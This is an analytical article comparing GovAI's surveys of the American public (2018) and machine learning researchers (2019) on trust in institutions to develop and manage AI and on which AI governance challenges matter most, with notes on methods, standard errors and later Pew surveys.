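# How AI researchers and the American public differ on AI: the GovAI surveys compared

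## How the two surveys were done and how far they can be compared

The American public ranks the US military among the institutions it trusts most to develop artificial intelligence (AI), while machine learning researchers rank it near the bottom.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) helped to run both surveys. GovAI studies the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, and in 2018 it was part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In June 2018 the political scientist Baobao Zhang and GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, surveyed 2,000 American adults. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports the results. In autumn 2019 Zhang, Dafoe and four co-authors asked 524 AI researchers overlapping questions, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the answers.

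The 2021 paper itself compares the two groups, plotting the researchers' answers beside the public's answers from the 2018 data. The second survey was designed with this comparison in mind. It kept the first survey's 13 AI problems (in shorter wording), its scale from 0 to 3 and all its companies, and added three Chinese companies.

### Why these two groups

Zhang and Dafoe observed that public opinion had shaped American policy on immigration, trade and climate change but had so far played little part in discussions of AI. They expected the public "to become more influential over time". In a 2020 conference paper on the same data, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they added that the public's trust in institutions can strongly affect how governments regulate a new technology.

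In a later handbook chapter, *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2021) made a fuller case for surveying the public. Zhang argued that the public is a major stakeholder in AI and so should have a voice in decisions about it, and that opinion surveys help to predict what voters and consumers will do. Austrians and Italians, for example, voted against nuclear power in referendums, and European shoppers have been reluctant to eat genetically modified food. In 2020, British students protested against an algorithm that had predicted their exam grades, and officials threw the grades out.

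The stakeholder argument holds even if people know little about AI. The predictive argument is more open to doubt because it depends on people acting on what they tell pollsters. Research on privacy has found that people who say they care about it do little to protect it, and Zhang concedes that the same may turn out to be true of AI.

Zhang and colleagues describe AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a term from international relations for a network of experts whose knowledge gives them a say in policy. Such communities helped develop the norms for nuclear weapons and for chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. AI researchers are close enough to the technology to notice new risks early, and they can choose whom to work for. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the company's computer vision work for the US Department of Defense,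 and Google decided not to renew the contract.

Zhang suggests that trust in AI may first rise with knowledge and then fall. Americans without technical training tend to be wary, those with a computer science or engineering degree are more favourable, and AI researchers seem increasingly alert to the technology's dangers. The two surveys can't settle this, because the evidence for the rise is the public's support for developing AI, while the evidence for the fall comes from researchers' answers to other questions.

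### The public sample

The survey firm YouGov ran the fieldwork online from 6 to 14 June 2018. Its respondents come from a panel of people who have agreed to take surveys, which is not a random sample of the population. To compensate for this, YouGov uses a method it calls sample matching, in which it starts with a list that represents the target population and looks for panel members who resemble the people on it.

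According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 of them to match a list built from the Census Bureau's 2016 American Community Survey on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted the 2,000 so that people from underrepresented groups counted for more. YouGov based the first weights on a statistical model of how the matched sample differed from the list in age, gender, race, education and region. Finally, it adjusted the weights so that the sample matched the 2016 presidential vote and the population's mix of gender, age, race and education.

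Matching and weighting can correct only for measured traits. If people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age and schooling, the weights won't remove the difference. Zhang and Dafoe called their results "more suggestive than conclusive", though the reason they gave was that they had aimed for breadth over depth.

### The researcher sample

Zhang and colleagues drew their sample from author lists because there is no census of AI researchers to match against. They emailed 3,030 people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Most of the list came from the 2018 conferences. Another group had published there in 2015 and had already answered a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a companion paper on the forecasting questions, could therefore check whether these people had changed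 their minds.

The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019 and took a median of 17 minutes. One respondent in ten, chosen by lottery, was to receive a $250 gift card. Of those invited, 524 people, or 17%, answered at least part of the survey. About 430, or roughly 14%, responded to the lists of AI problems and institutions, on which the comparison with the public depends.

With a response rate that low, the results could be skewed if the people who replied differed from those who didn't. To check, the survey team looked up public information on all the respondents and a random sample of 446 non-respondents. The two groups were similar in gender (91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents were men) and in the places where they had studied and worked. Respondents were less senior, with an average h-index of 14.4 against 19.7 for non-respondents. (An h-index of 14 means that 14 of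 a researcher's papers have each been cited at least 14 times.) A third of respondents were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of non-respondents. Respondents were also more likely to work in academia (80% against 68%).

Zhang and colleagues saw no "concerning levels of response bias" in this. That seems fair for the traits they could look up, but they couldn't tell from CVs whether people with strong feelings about AI governance were more likely to reply. They add that the conferences lean toward theoretical work and machine learning, so engineers who build products and people who take other approaches to AI are probably underrepresented.

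### Five items each

Each person in either survey rated five randomly chosen items from each list. The lists contained 13 AI problems in both surveys, 13 or 15 institutions in the public survey, and about 20 institutions in the researcher survey. Asking about only five items kept the questionnaires short, and choosing them at random avoided biasing the averages.

Because each respondent rated only some of the items, each item has fewer ratings, typically 600 to 800 from the public but only 100 to 180 from researchers. The US military has fewer still, because only researchers working in the US or China were asked about it, and 56 of those based in the US gave a rating. The results also show little about how any one person would rank the whole list. If data privacy scores above hiring bias, that is mostly because one set of people rated data privacy higher than another set rated hiring bias.

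Almost every question offered "I don't know" as an answer. In both surveys, the authors kept the people who chose it and filled in the overall weighted mean in place of a rating. The percentages in Zhang and Dafoe's appendix show the effect. Of the 638 Americans asked about the US military developing AI, 83 did not know. Those with an opinion averaged 1.59, but the published mean is 1.56. For Facebook, the mean rises from 0.79 to 0.85. Both shifts are toward the middle, which suggests that the fill-in value was an average across all the institutions, around 1.3. The rule therefore slightly lowers the means for trusted institutions and raises them for distrusted ones. It also makes the results look a little more precise than they are, because it counts people without an opinion as if they had given a typical one.

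The effect is small compared with the gaps of most interest. But nobody outside the project can correct the researchers' figures for it, because the paper doesn't give the number of "don't know" answers for each item on these lists.

### Judging a gap between two means

Every mean rating in the two surveys comes with a standard error, which measures how far a sample's average may differ from the true average by chance. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the mean. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a sample four times as large is only twice as precise. The public's mean ratings are roughly twice as precise as the researchers', with standard errors of about 0.03 on most items, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the researchers.

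To judge whether two groups differ, one needs the standard error of the gap itself. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors:

SE of gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A gap more than about twice this size is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Here are three examples, with standard errors in brackets.

| Item | Researchers | Public | Gap | SE of gap | Gap ÷ SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
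| Importance of hiring bias | 2.18 (0.06) | 2.54 (0.03) | 0.36 | 0.067 | 5.4 |
| Importance of data privacy | 2.55 (0.05) | 2.62 (0.03) | 0.07 | 0.058 | 1.2 |
| Trust in Microsoft | 1.43 (0.07) | 1.26 (0.03) | 0.17 | 0.076 | 2.2 |

The groups clearly differ on hiring bias but may not differ on data privacy. The gap for Microsoft is statistically significant even though its two confidence intervals overlap. It is included because many readers take overlap to mean "no difference".

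It passes only narrowly, though, which calls for some caution when there are many comparisons. Even if the two groups agreed perfectly on all 13 AI problems, there would be an almost one in two chance that at least one gap looked significant, assuming the 13 tests were independent. This is a reason to doubt a ratio of 2.2, but not a ratio of 5.

### What the standard errors leave out

These calculations account only for chance, not for the several differences in how and when the questions were asked and who was asked.

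The researchers were surveyed fifteen months after the public. Between the surveys, OpenAI, which the public survey had given as an example of a non-profit, announced that it would become a "capped-profit" company, a hybrid of a non-profit and a for-profit. Researchers were therefore rating a somewhat different organisation. The public chose one of four labelled answers, while researchers rating the AI problems used a slider that also accepted values in between. The wording of many items also changed, which affects some comparisons more than others.

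The public sample is American, while about 54% of the researchers worked in North America, 33% in Europe and 12% in Asia. Only 27% of the researchers had taken their first degree in North America. For the trust questions, Zhang and colleagues also publish the ratings of researchers based in the US, which allows a closer comparison, but each of those ratings comes from only 44 to 63 people, many of whom may have grown up elsewhere.

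The most serious obstacle, I would say, if a single one had to be picked, is composition.

The authors weighted the public sample to represent American adults but did not reweight it to match the researchers. The researchers were 91% male and, judging by their graduation dates, mostly in their thirties or younger. In the public sample, 48% were men, about two thirds were 38 or older, and fewer than a third had finished a four-year degree. Differences between the groups' answers may therefore reflect sex, age or schooling as much as knowledge of AI.

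Among the researchers, men rated the AI problems 0.28 points lower than other respondents did, regardless of the problem. If men and women in the general public differed by as much, a public that was 91% male would give ratings roughly 0.12 points lower, which would account for only a third of the gap on hiring bias.

Anyone could do part of the reweighting, because the public survey's data are openly available on the Harvard Dataverse and could be weighted toward the researchers' published profile. But few people in the sample resemble a machine learning researcher. Only 195 of the 2,000 had a degree in computer science or engineering, which leaves about 75 of them for each AI problem. Zhang and colleagues did not release the researchers' full data, because they had promised respondents privacy and a few personal details could be enough to identify someone in so small a field. They released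 breakdowns by country, region and workplace instead.

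## Trust in militaries, companies, governments and international bodies

Both surveys measured trust on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal), but they worded the questions differently.

Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that an organisation could strongly shape advanced AI, and to say how much they would trust it to do so in the public's best interests. Zhang and Dafoe instead asked the public how much "confidence" they had in some organisations to develop AI in the public's best interests, and in others to manage its development and use. They asked both questions about the tech companies.

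The researchers were asked to assume that each organisation had the power to act, so they had mainly its intentions to judge. Members of the public could also give an organisation a low rating because they thought it was ineffective. Someone who thinks the United Nations (UN) means well but has little power might rate it high on the researchers' question and low on the public's.

Asking about developing AI rather than managing it changed the public's trust ratings slightly. The public rated Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon 0.09 to 0.16 points higher for developing AI than for managing it, and Facebook slightly lower. These differences give a rough idea of how much wording could affect a comparison between the US military, which the public rated only for developing AI, and the UN, which it rated only for managing AI.

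The table gives mean ratings, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is the mean rating from US-based researchers minus the public's.

| Institution | All researchers | US-based researchers | Public | Public's question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military | – | 0.73 (0.10) | 1.56 (0.04) | develop | −0.83 |
| US government | 0.94 (0.07) | 1.11 (0.11) | 1.05 (0.04) | manage | +0.06 |
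| UN | 1.74 (0.08) | 1.77 (0.10) | 1.06 (0.03) | manage | +0.71 |
| Scientific organisations | 2.12 (0.06) | 2.09 (0.10) | 1.35 (0.03) | manage | +0.74 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 (0.06) | 1.86 (0.09) | 1.35 (0.03) | manage | +0.51 |

The Partnership on AI is a consortium of tech companies, academics and civil society groups.

### The US government and the tech companies

The two groups trust the US government about equally. Both rate it close to 1 ("not too much" trust), and the gap of 0.06 is half its standard error.

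Researchers and the public seem to differ more over companies. Zhang and colleagues' chart shows a mean trust score of 0.98 among researchers and 1.33 among the public. But the researchers' score is an average over ten named firms, including three Chinese ones (Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba) that scored between 0.50 and 0.69, whereas the public's score is for "tech companies" in general. The public trusted "tech companies" more than any company they rated by name.

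A fairer comparison uses the five US firms that both groups rated.

| Company | All researchers | US-based researchers | Public, published average | Public, develop | Public, manage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.26 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
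| Mean of the five | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

The gap shrinks from 0.35 to 0.07 because the researchers' average rises by 0.08 when limited to these five firms, and the public's falls by 0.20 when named firms replace the general label. The gap between US-based researchers and the public is 0.01.

The public's published averages are meant to combine the ratings for developing and managing AI, but those for Facebook (0.78) and Amazon (1.22) are lower than both of the ratings they combine. An average can't be lower than both, so either one set of figures contains an error or the two were calculated differently. Averaging the "develop" and "manage" columns directly gives the public a mean of 1.20. The gap is then 0.14 for all researchers and 0.08 for those in the US. A gap of 0.14 is probably more than chance, but it is less than half of the original 0.35.

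Although the averages are similar, the two groups disagreed about some individual firms. Researchers rated Amazon 0.34 points lower than the public did, a gap of about five standard errors, and Facebook 0.20 points lower. They rated Microsoft and Google somewhat higher. Researchers may distinguish more sharply between these companies because they know them as employers and publishers of research, but neither survey asked people to explain their ratings.

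Both groups put Facebook last among the US firms. The public survey took place two months after Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to Congress about the leak of users' data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The scandal probably doesn't fully explain the low rating, because Zhang and Dafoe had already found unusually low confidence in Facebook in a pilot survey in July 2017.

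Researchers gave OpenAI their highest rating for any company, 1.50. The public gave 1.44 to "a non-profit AI research organization", with OpenAI as the example. The similarity means little, because the public were rating a type of organisation, 23% of them had no opinion, and OpenAI had changed its status by the time researchers rated it.

### International and scientific bodies

Researchers trusted the UN far more than the public did, and the Europeans in the sample do not seem to explain the gap. Researchers based in the US gave the UN an average of 1.77, slightly above the 1.74 for researchers as a whole, and the 22 who had taken their first degree in the US averaged 1.73.

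The choice of verb cannot explain much of the gap either. The largest difference between ratings for developing and managing AI was 0.16 points for any company, and adding that much to the public's rating of the UN would still leave a gap of more than half a point. It is harder to rule out that the public were judging the UN's competence. About 32% of them had no confidence at all in the UN to manage AI, but we can't tell from their answers whether they doubted its motives or its ability.

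Researchers trusted scientific organisations most, perhaps partly out of professional loyalty. Both questionnaires gave the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society for the field, as the example, so researchers were in effect rating their own profession. Academics rated such organisations higher (2.17) than researchers in industry did (1.77), which fits this explanation, but the industry rating was still well above the public's 1.35. Among the public, 21% answered "I don't know".

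Researchers also gave 2.08 to an intergovernmental AI research organisation similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The public gave 1.30 to intergovernmental research organisations such as CERN. Zhang and Dafoe included this item because some policy researchers had proposed a politically neutral AI development centre modelled on CERN. A proposed body has no record to judge, so the researchers' high rating may reflect approval of the idea more than trust earned by experience. Zhang and colleagues point out that the neutral, scientific bodies researchers trusted most played only a small part in developing and managing AI.

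### The gap over the US military

Only 56 US-based researchers rated the US military, but that is enough to establish a gap this large:

SE of gap = √(0.10² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.108

95% interval = 0.83 ± 1.96 × 0.108 ≈ 0.62 to 1.04

Even the lower end is more than half a step on a three-step scale. The public might have rated the military lower for managing AI, and subtracting 0.16 points to allow for this leaves a gap of 0.67.

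The breakdowns by group make some other explanations less likely. Researchers with a first degree from the US gave the US military 0.92, which suggests that foreign-born researchers cannot account for the whole gap, though only 17 people were in this group. Academics gave it 0.54, while the 19 researchers in industry gave it 1.00, which is also well below the public's score. The high proportion of men among the researchers is an unlikely cause too, because male researchers were, if anything, slightly more trusting of institutions in general than their colleagues.

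US-based researchers trusted the US government more than the US military (1.11 to 0.73), while the public had more confidence in the military than in the civilian government to develop AI (1.56 to 1.16). Researchers outside the US also trusted the government of the country where they worked more than its military (1.33 to 0.83), so researchers' wariness of the military is not limited to the US armed forces.

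### Which military work researchers oppose

Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents whether researchers in their country should work on three kinds of AI for its military or intelligence agencies. Opposition was strongest to lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and fire on targets by themselves once a human has activated them. 58% strongly opposed this work and another 16% somewhat opposed it. For surveillance tools, the figures were 20% and 21%. For logistics, such as software for storing and transporting supplies, they were 6% and 8%, while 44% were in favour.

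Among those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid such a project if their own organisation took it up, and 42% (31% of everyone who answered about these weapons) said they would resign or threaten to. It is easy to threaten resignation in a questionnaire, so these figures are a better measure of how strongly opponents feel than of what they would do.

Some of Google's staff had feared that the military would use Project Maven's image recognition for targeting. Among the researchers, 59% supported Google's decision not to renew its Project Maven contract and 9% opposed it. The researchers most opposed to work on autonomous weapons tended to support the decision most strongly. At the time, Google also said that it would not support the use of AI in weapons, a pledge it dropped in February 2025.

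Most of the researchers worked in universities, where people can more easily avoid military projects. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), surveyed people in industry for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*. They used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at companies in six US metropolitan areas, emailed about 4,000 of them in spring 2020, and received 160 responses.

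Fewer than a quarter of Aiken and colleagues' respondents felt negative about working on an AI project funded by the US Department of Defense, while about 38% felt positive and nearly 40% were neutral. Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about one hypothetical contract. Among those who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the US, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented reality headsets for US soldiers in battle. Each of these groups had only about 20 people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found for logistics and weapons.

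Aiken and colleagues compared trust ratings from 75 of these industry professionals with the GovAI public data. The professionals had less trust in the US military to develop AI than the public did, but slightly more trust in the US government. The mostly academic researchers differed from the public in the same way. The professionals trusted academia and their own employers most, which lends some support to the idea that people favour institutions they belong to.

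The survey's weak point is its 4% response rate. Aiken and colleagues found that their respondents resembled other AI professionals in employer size, location and type of work, but they could not check whether feelings about the military affected who replied. CSET later compared the results with another survey of tech workers. In both surveys, most respondents were willing to work on Defense Department projects.

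### Does general confidence in the military explain the gap?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Americans trust the military with AI because they trust the military in general. They cite a survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in which 83% of adults had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's best interests.

If this is right, institutions should rank in roughly the same order for AI as they do in general, and they do. Zhang and Dafoe cite an earlier Pew survey in which a large majority had confidence in the military and in scientists, while 73% had little or none in elected officials. For AI, too, the military and university researchers ranked highest and the federal government ranked near the bottom.

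Many Americans who trust the military seem less sure of it when it comes to AI. Only 49% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the military to develop AI, 34 points fewer than had confidence in it generally. Excluding people who answered "I don't know" raises the figure only to 56%. There was no similar drop for the federal government. 27% had confidence in it to manage AI, about as many as had confidence in elected officials. These comparisons are rough because they come from different surveys with somewhat different questions.

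The explanation also covers only the public's side of the gap. Extending it to researchers would require evidence that they have little confidence in the military generally, and Zhang and colleagues did not report on that. Aiken and colleagues' findings suggest a different explanation. Their respondents trusted the US government more than the average American did, and most viewed the Navy favourably. When asked about the drawbacks of Defense Department work, they most often chose discomfort with how the department might use the work.

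This fits the researchers' answers about particular projects. Only 14% objected to helping the military with logistics, which people who objected to the military as an institution would presumably oppose. The most likely explanation is that the public were mainly rating the armed forces they know, while many researchers were thinking about what armed forces might do with AI.

### Confidence in government and companies since then

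The closest later counterpart to the GovAI comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025. In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed about 5,400 American adults from a panel it recruits at random, and about 1,000 experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences. All the experts lived in the US, which avoids the GovAI comparison's problem of comparing researchers from many countries with the American public.

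In Pew Research Center's surveys, the two groups again had similar doubts about government and companies. More than half of each had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, or in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Both groups also worried about lax government oversight. Pew's confidence questions did not cover the military, so it is unclear from them whether the widest gap, in trust in the military, has lasted.

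In Pew's survey, experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly. The 2019 survey found no consistent divide. Researchers in industry trusted Microsoft and Facebook more than academics did, but trusted Google, Apple, Amazon and OpenAI less. Opinion may have shifted since, or the results may differ because the questions did, since someone in industry might defend companies in general while distrusting particular competitors.

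Public confidence in companies appears to have fallen. The Next Web (2026) reports newer Pew figures showing that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. In 2018, the closest figures from Zhang and Dafoe were 43% for tech companies developing AI and 60% for the federal government managing it. Because the wording and the panels differ, the seven-point rise for government may not reflect a real change in opinion, though the 16-point rise for companies is more likely to.

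Trust in government also differs by party. In a March 2025 Pew survey reported by The Next Web, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI.

These ratings may affect which policies people support. In the 2018 data, trust in institutions did not predict support for developing AI, although studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found such a link. However, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which used a 2023 survey of Americans, found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to favour regulating AI, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. If these associations are causal, falling trust in companies would increase support for regulation, and distrust of the government would reduce it.

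## Which AI problems each group thinks most need managing

In both surveys, respondents rated how important it is for tech companies and governments to "carefully manage" 13 AI problems ("governance challenges") over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The two groups gave most of the challenges similar ratings but disagreed sharply about the importance of managing rivalry between the US and China.

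The table uses the figures Zhang and colleagues published for both groups. The gap is the researchers' mean minus the public's, and the last column gives the gap's absolute value divided by its standard error.

| Challenge | Researchers | Public | Gap | Gap ÷ SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 | −0.75 | 9.8 |
| Hiring bias | 2.18 | 2.54 | −0.36 | 5.4 |
| Technological unemployment | 2.27 | 2.50 | −0.23 | 3.4 |
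| Value alignment | 2.35 | 2.55 | −0.20 | 3.0 |
| Cyber attacks | 2.40 | 2.59 | −0.19 | 3.5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 | −0.11 | 1.7 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 | −0.07 | 1.2 |
| Disease diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 | −0.07 | 1.2 |
| Digital manipulation | 2.47 | 2.53 | −0.06 | 1.0 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 | −0.03 | 0.5 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 | +0.02 | 0.4 |
| Criminal justice bias | 2.59 | 2.53 | +0.06 | 1.0 |
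| Critical AI systems failure | 2.57 | 2.47 | +0.10 | 1.7 |

Value alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Digital manipulation means using AI to spread fake or harmful content online.

### Where the groups agree

Both groups rank data privacy, surveillance and the safety of autonomous vehicles among the five AI problems that most need managing. The researchers' top five also includes criminal justice bias and critical AI systems failure, while the public's includes cyber attacks and autonomous weapons.

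The public's ranking means little because all 13 of its ratings lie within 0.15 points of each other. Value alignment, for example, missed the public's top five by 0.01 points. More than half of the public called each challenge "very important", which left little room for any to stand out. Researchers' ratings varied more, spanning 0.41 points even without the US-China item.

Zhang and Dafoe gave a different list of the public's priorities in 2019, with digital manipulation in the top four. They picked the challenges that scored high on both importance and likelihood of affecting large numbers of people. On importance alone, digital manipulation comes joint eighth. The researcher survey had no question about likelihood, so the two groups can be compared only on importance.

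Zhang and colleagues say that researchers placed "slightly more importance" than the public on critical systems failure, criminal justice bias and autonomous vehicles. The differences are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, each with a 95% margin of error of about 0.11, so all three could be due to chance. The five largest gaps in the other direction, where the public placed more importance on the problem, are much less likely to be chance results. All five remain significant after a strict correction for making 13 comparisons, though value alignment only narrowly does. The correction raises the required ratio of gap to standard error from about 2 to 2.9.

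The two groups' average ratings for surveillance were close, but researchers' ratings varied by where they had studied. Those who took their first degree in Europe rated it 2.81, the highest score any regional group gave to any challenge, while the 27 who had studied in China rated it 2.10.

### What each group read

Researchers rated one-line items, while the public read a paragraph about each challenge that usually described how things could go wrong. The public's questionnaire also lists two questions about likelihood (in the US and worldwide) before the one about importance. Reading about a danger and judging its likelihood first might make it seem more important. If so, the effect was probably small on most items, since the two groups gave nearly the same ratings to privacy, surveillance and vehicles. Alternatively, researchers may have been more concerned to begin with, which would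 have offset the effect.

Ten of the 13 headlines stayed almost the same, but researchers didn't see the public's paragraphs. Comparing hiring bias with criminal justice bias helps test whether this affected the hiring ratings. The public's paragraphs on the two were nearly identical (the one on criminal justice mentions "hiring decisions", apparently by mistake), and the researchers' lines differed only in the setting. The public rated the two items almost equally, while researchers rated hiring 0.41 points lower than criminal justice. The wording changed in the same way for both items, so the change can't easily explain why a gap between the two groups appeared on only one. Researchers may think that an unfair prison sentence is worse than an unfair rejection for a job.

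The extra text may have mattered more for value alignment. The public read that AI systems might unintentionally go against their users' values, "such as physically harming people", whereas researchers saw only the general aim of safe, trustworthy and aligned systems. In a 2019 interview, Zhang was somewhat surprised that the public gave such an abstract idea so much importance. The example of physical harm may partly explain this. The public also read about specific dangers from cyber attacks, including attacks that shut down power grids and hospital networks.

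The unemployment item has a different problem, which affects both groups. It was worded as guaranteeing a good standard of living for people who lose their jobs to automation. Someone who expects mass unemployment but dislikes such a guarantee could give it a low rating.

For the remaining three challenges, the two groups were rating different things.

| Challenge | What the public rated | What researchers rated |
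|---|---|---|
| US-China | Preventing the escalation of an AI "arms race", with a warning about accidents involving nuclear weapons | Reducing risks from "competition" over AI |
| Autonomous weapons | A ban | Treaties to prevent misuse |
| Critical AI systems failure | Preventing failures that some fear could kill at least 10% of humanity | Preventing failures such as a regional power outage lasting days or a trillion-dollar market crash |

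The public rated critical systems failure the least important of the 13 problems, below value alignment, although its description involved far more deaths. Zhang and Dafoe take this to mean that people gave less weight to dangers they thought unlikely. That explanation fits this item but not autonomous weapons, which the public thought equally unlikely to affect large numbers of Americans (55% for each) and still ranked third for importance. Researchers were considering a smaller and more believable disaster, so their slightly higher rating of critical systems failure is no evidence that they worry more about AI failures.

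The small gap on autonomous weapons is also hard to interpret. Someone who supports a ban might think that treaties against "misuse" are too weak to matter, or might welcome them as more achievable than a ban.

### The US-China gap

The change of wording is the biggest problem here because "competition", unlike "arms race", can mean ordinary commercial or scientific rivalry. The researchers' average would presumably have been higher than 1.77 if their question had mentioned nuclear escalation.

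An experiment in the public survey gives a rough idea of how much such a warning can affect people's answers. All 2,000 people read that an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. About a quarter of them, chosen at random, also read almost the same warning as in the US-China item, followed by a quotation from Elon Musk about World War Three. Of those who read no additional message, 49% agreed that the US should invest more in military AI, compared with 46% of those who read the warning. Agreement that the US should work hard to cooperate with China was about two points higher among those who read the warning.

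These effects are small, so it is doubtful that the warning alone produced a gap of 0.75. However, the experiment measured views on policy, not ratings of importance. It also can't isolate the effect of the phrase "arms race", because everyone read it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest another way their question may have produced the low rating. Researchers may believe the risks are real but doubt that it helps for "tech companies and governments" to try to manage them. This is plausible, since the governments in question are the ones competing, and researchers gave the Chinese government a trust rating of only 0.38. But the public's question used the same phrase, and the trust ratings showed that the public had no more faith in the US government than researchers did. Researchers also gave 2.47 to treaties on autonomous weapons, which would depend on governments too. I find it more likely that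 many researchers didn't see "competition" as much of a danger.

Nationality explains little of the gap. Researchers with a first degree from the US gave the item a mean score of 1.90, still 0.62 (about five standard errors) below the American public. The mean was 1.59 for those who had studied in Europe and 2.26 for those who had studied in China, but the China group had only 17 people and its difference from the US graduates is not statistically significant. The mean for Asia as a whole was 1.84, which implies that graduates from the rest of Asia averaged about 1.6, much like the Europeans. People from the two rival countries may take the rivalry more seriously, but the groups are too small to be sure.

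### Could age and training explain the gaps?

The researchers were younger than the public and had far more technical training, and both traits were associated with lower ratings among the public. Zhang and Dafoe found that 85% of Americans older than 73 considered each challenge very important, compared with 40% of those younger than 38. People with computing or engineering degrees also rated all the challenges lower.

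Zhang and Dafoe estimated the effect of each trait with a regression, a statistical model that holds the other traits constant. The model lets these effects vary by challenge, and the published figures are for hiring bias. People aged 54 to 72 rated it 0.35 points higher than people under 38 did, and those aged 73 and older rated it 0.44 points higher. People with a computing or engineering degree rated it 0.35 points lower than those without one. Programming experience made no difference once the model accounted for degrees.

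Among the public, men rated hiring bias only 0.02 points higher than women did, well within the margin of error. Male researchers gave lower ratings than their colleagues, but the public doesn't show the same pattern, at least on this item. A public sample with more men would therefore have done little to close the hiring gap.

Adding up the published effects gives an estimate of how an American who resembles a typical researcher would rate hiring bias. For an employed man under 38 with a computing degree, the estimate is between 1.97 and 2.25, depending mainly on income and party. The researchers' mean was 2.18, so age and training could explain the whole gap between researchers and the public on this issue. The estimate is rough because so few people in the public sample had computing degrees.

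The same reasoning fails for China. If age and training lower every rating by a similar amount, they should produce similar gaps on all 13 challenges, but on the other twelve, researchers averaged only about 0.1 points below the public. Age and training could easily account for a general difference of that size. They could explain the 0.75-point gap on China only if young people with technical degrees were unusually unconcerned about China in particular. Zhang and Dafoe reported no such pattern, though they left out the part of the regression that would show it.

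If young Americans with computing degrees do give low ratings to nearly every challenge, then researchers are more concerned than this similar group about privacy, surveillance and most of the other challenges. This would fit Zhang's suggestion that wariness of AI returns among those who know it best.

### Concerns in later surveys

No later survey of both groups appears to have repeated the US-China question. The closest match for the other challenges is Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, which asked American adults and AI experts how concerned they were about particular problems. The figures below are the percentages who were extremely or very concerned.

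| Concern | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |
| Loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Job loss | 25% | 56% |

The agreement about inaccurate information resembles the earlier agreement about digital manipulation. The groups also agreed about bias, which suggests that the 2019 disagreement was specific to hiring. Pew also found that among experts, women were far more worried than men about bias and data misuse, while most differences between men and women in the general public were minimal. The GovAI surveys found the same contrast.

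The groups now differ most clearly on jobs. In 2018 the public ranked technological unemployment twelfth of 13 problems. *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*, published by TechRadar in August 2026, reports that losing jobs to AI is now Americans' main fear about the technology. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes similar pessimism in a survey of 37 countries. Some of the apparent rise may come from how the question was worded, since people can fear for their jobs without wanting a guaranteed standard of living.

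Experts' priorities may also have changed. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most from a list of 24. Weapons and cyber attacks, a single category, came first, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Researchers had ranked cyber attacks ninth in 2019, but the comparison is loose because the experts and the categories differ. The 2026 experts were also far from a consensus. If they had picked at random, each area would have received 12.5% on average.

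The public seems more worried than AI researchers about the largest dangers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which American voters thought risks to society as a whole were more likely and more serious than AI experts did. This is another reason to distrust the 2019 result for critical systems failure, where researchers gave a slightly higher rating than the public but were rating a much milder scenario.

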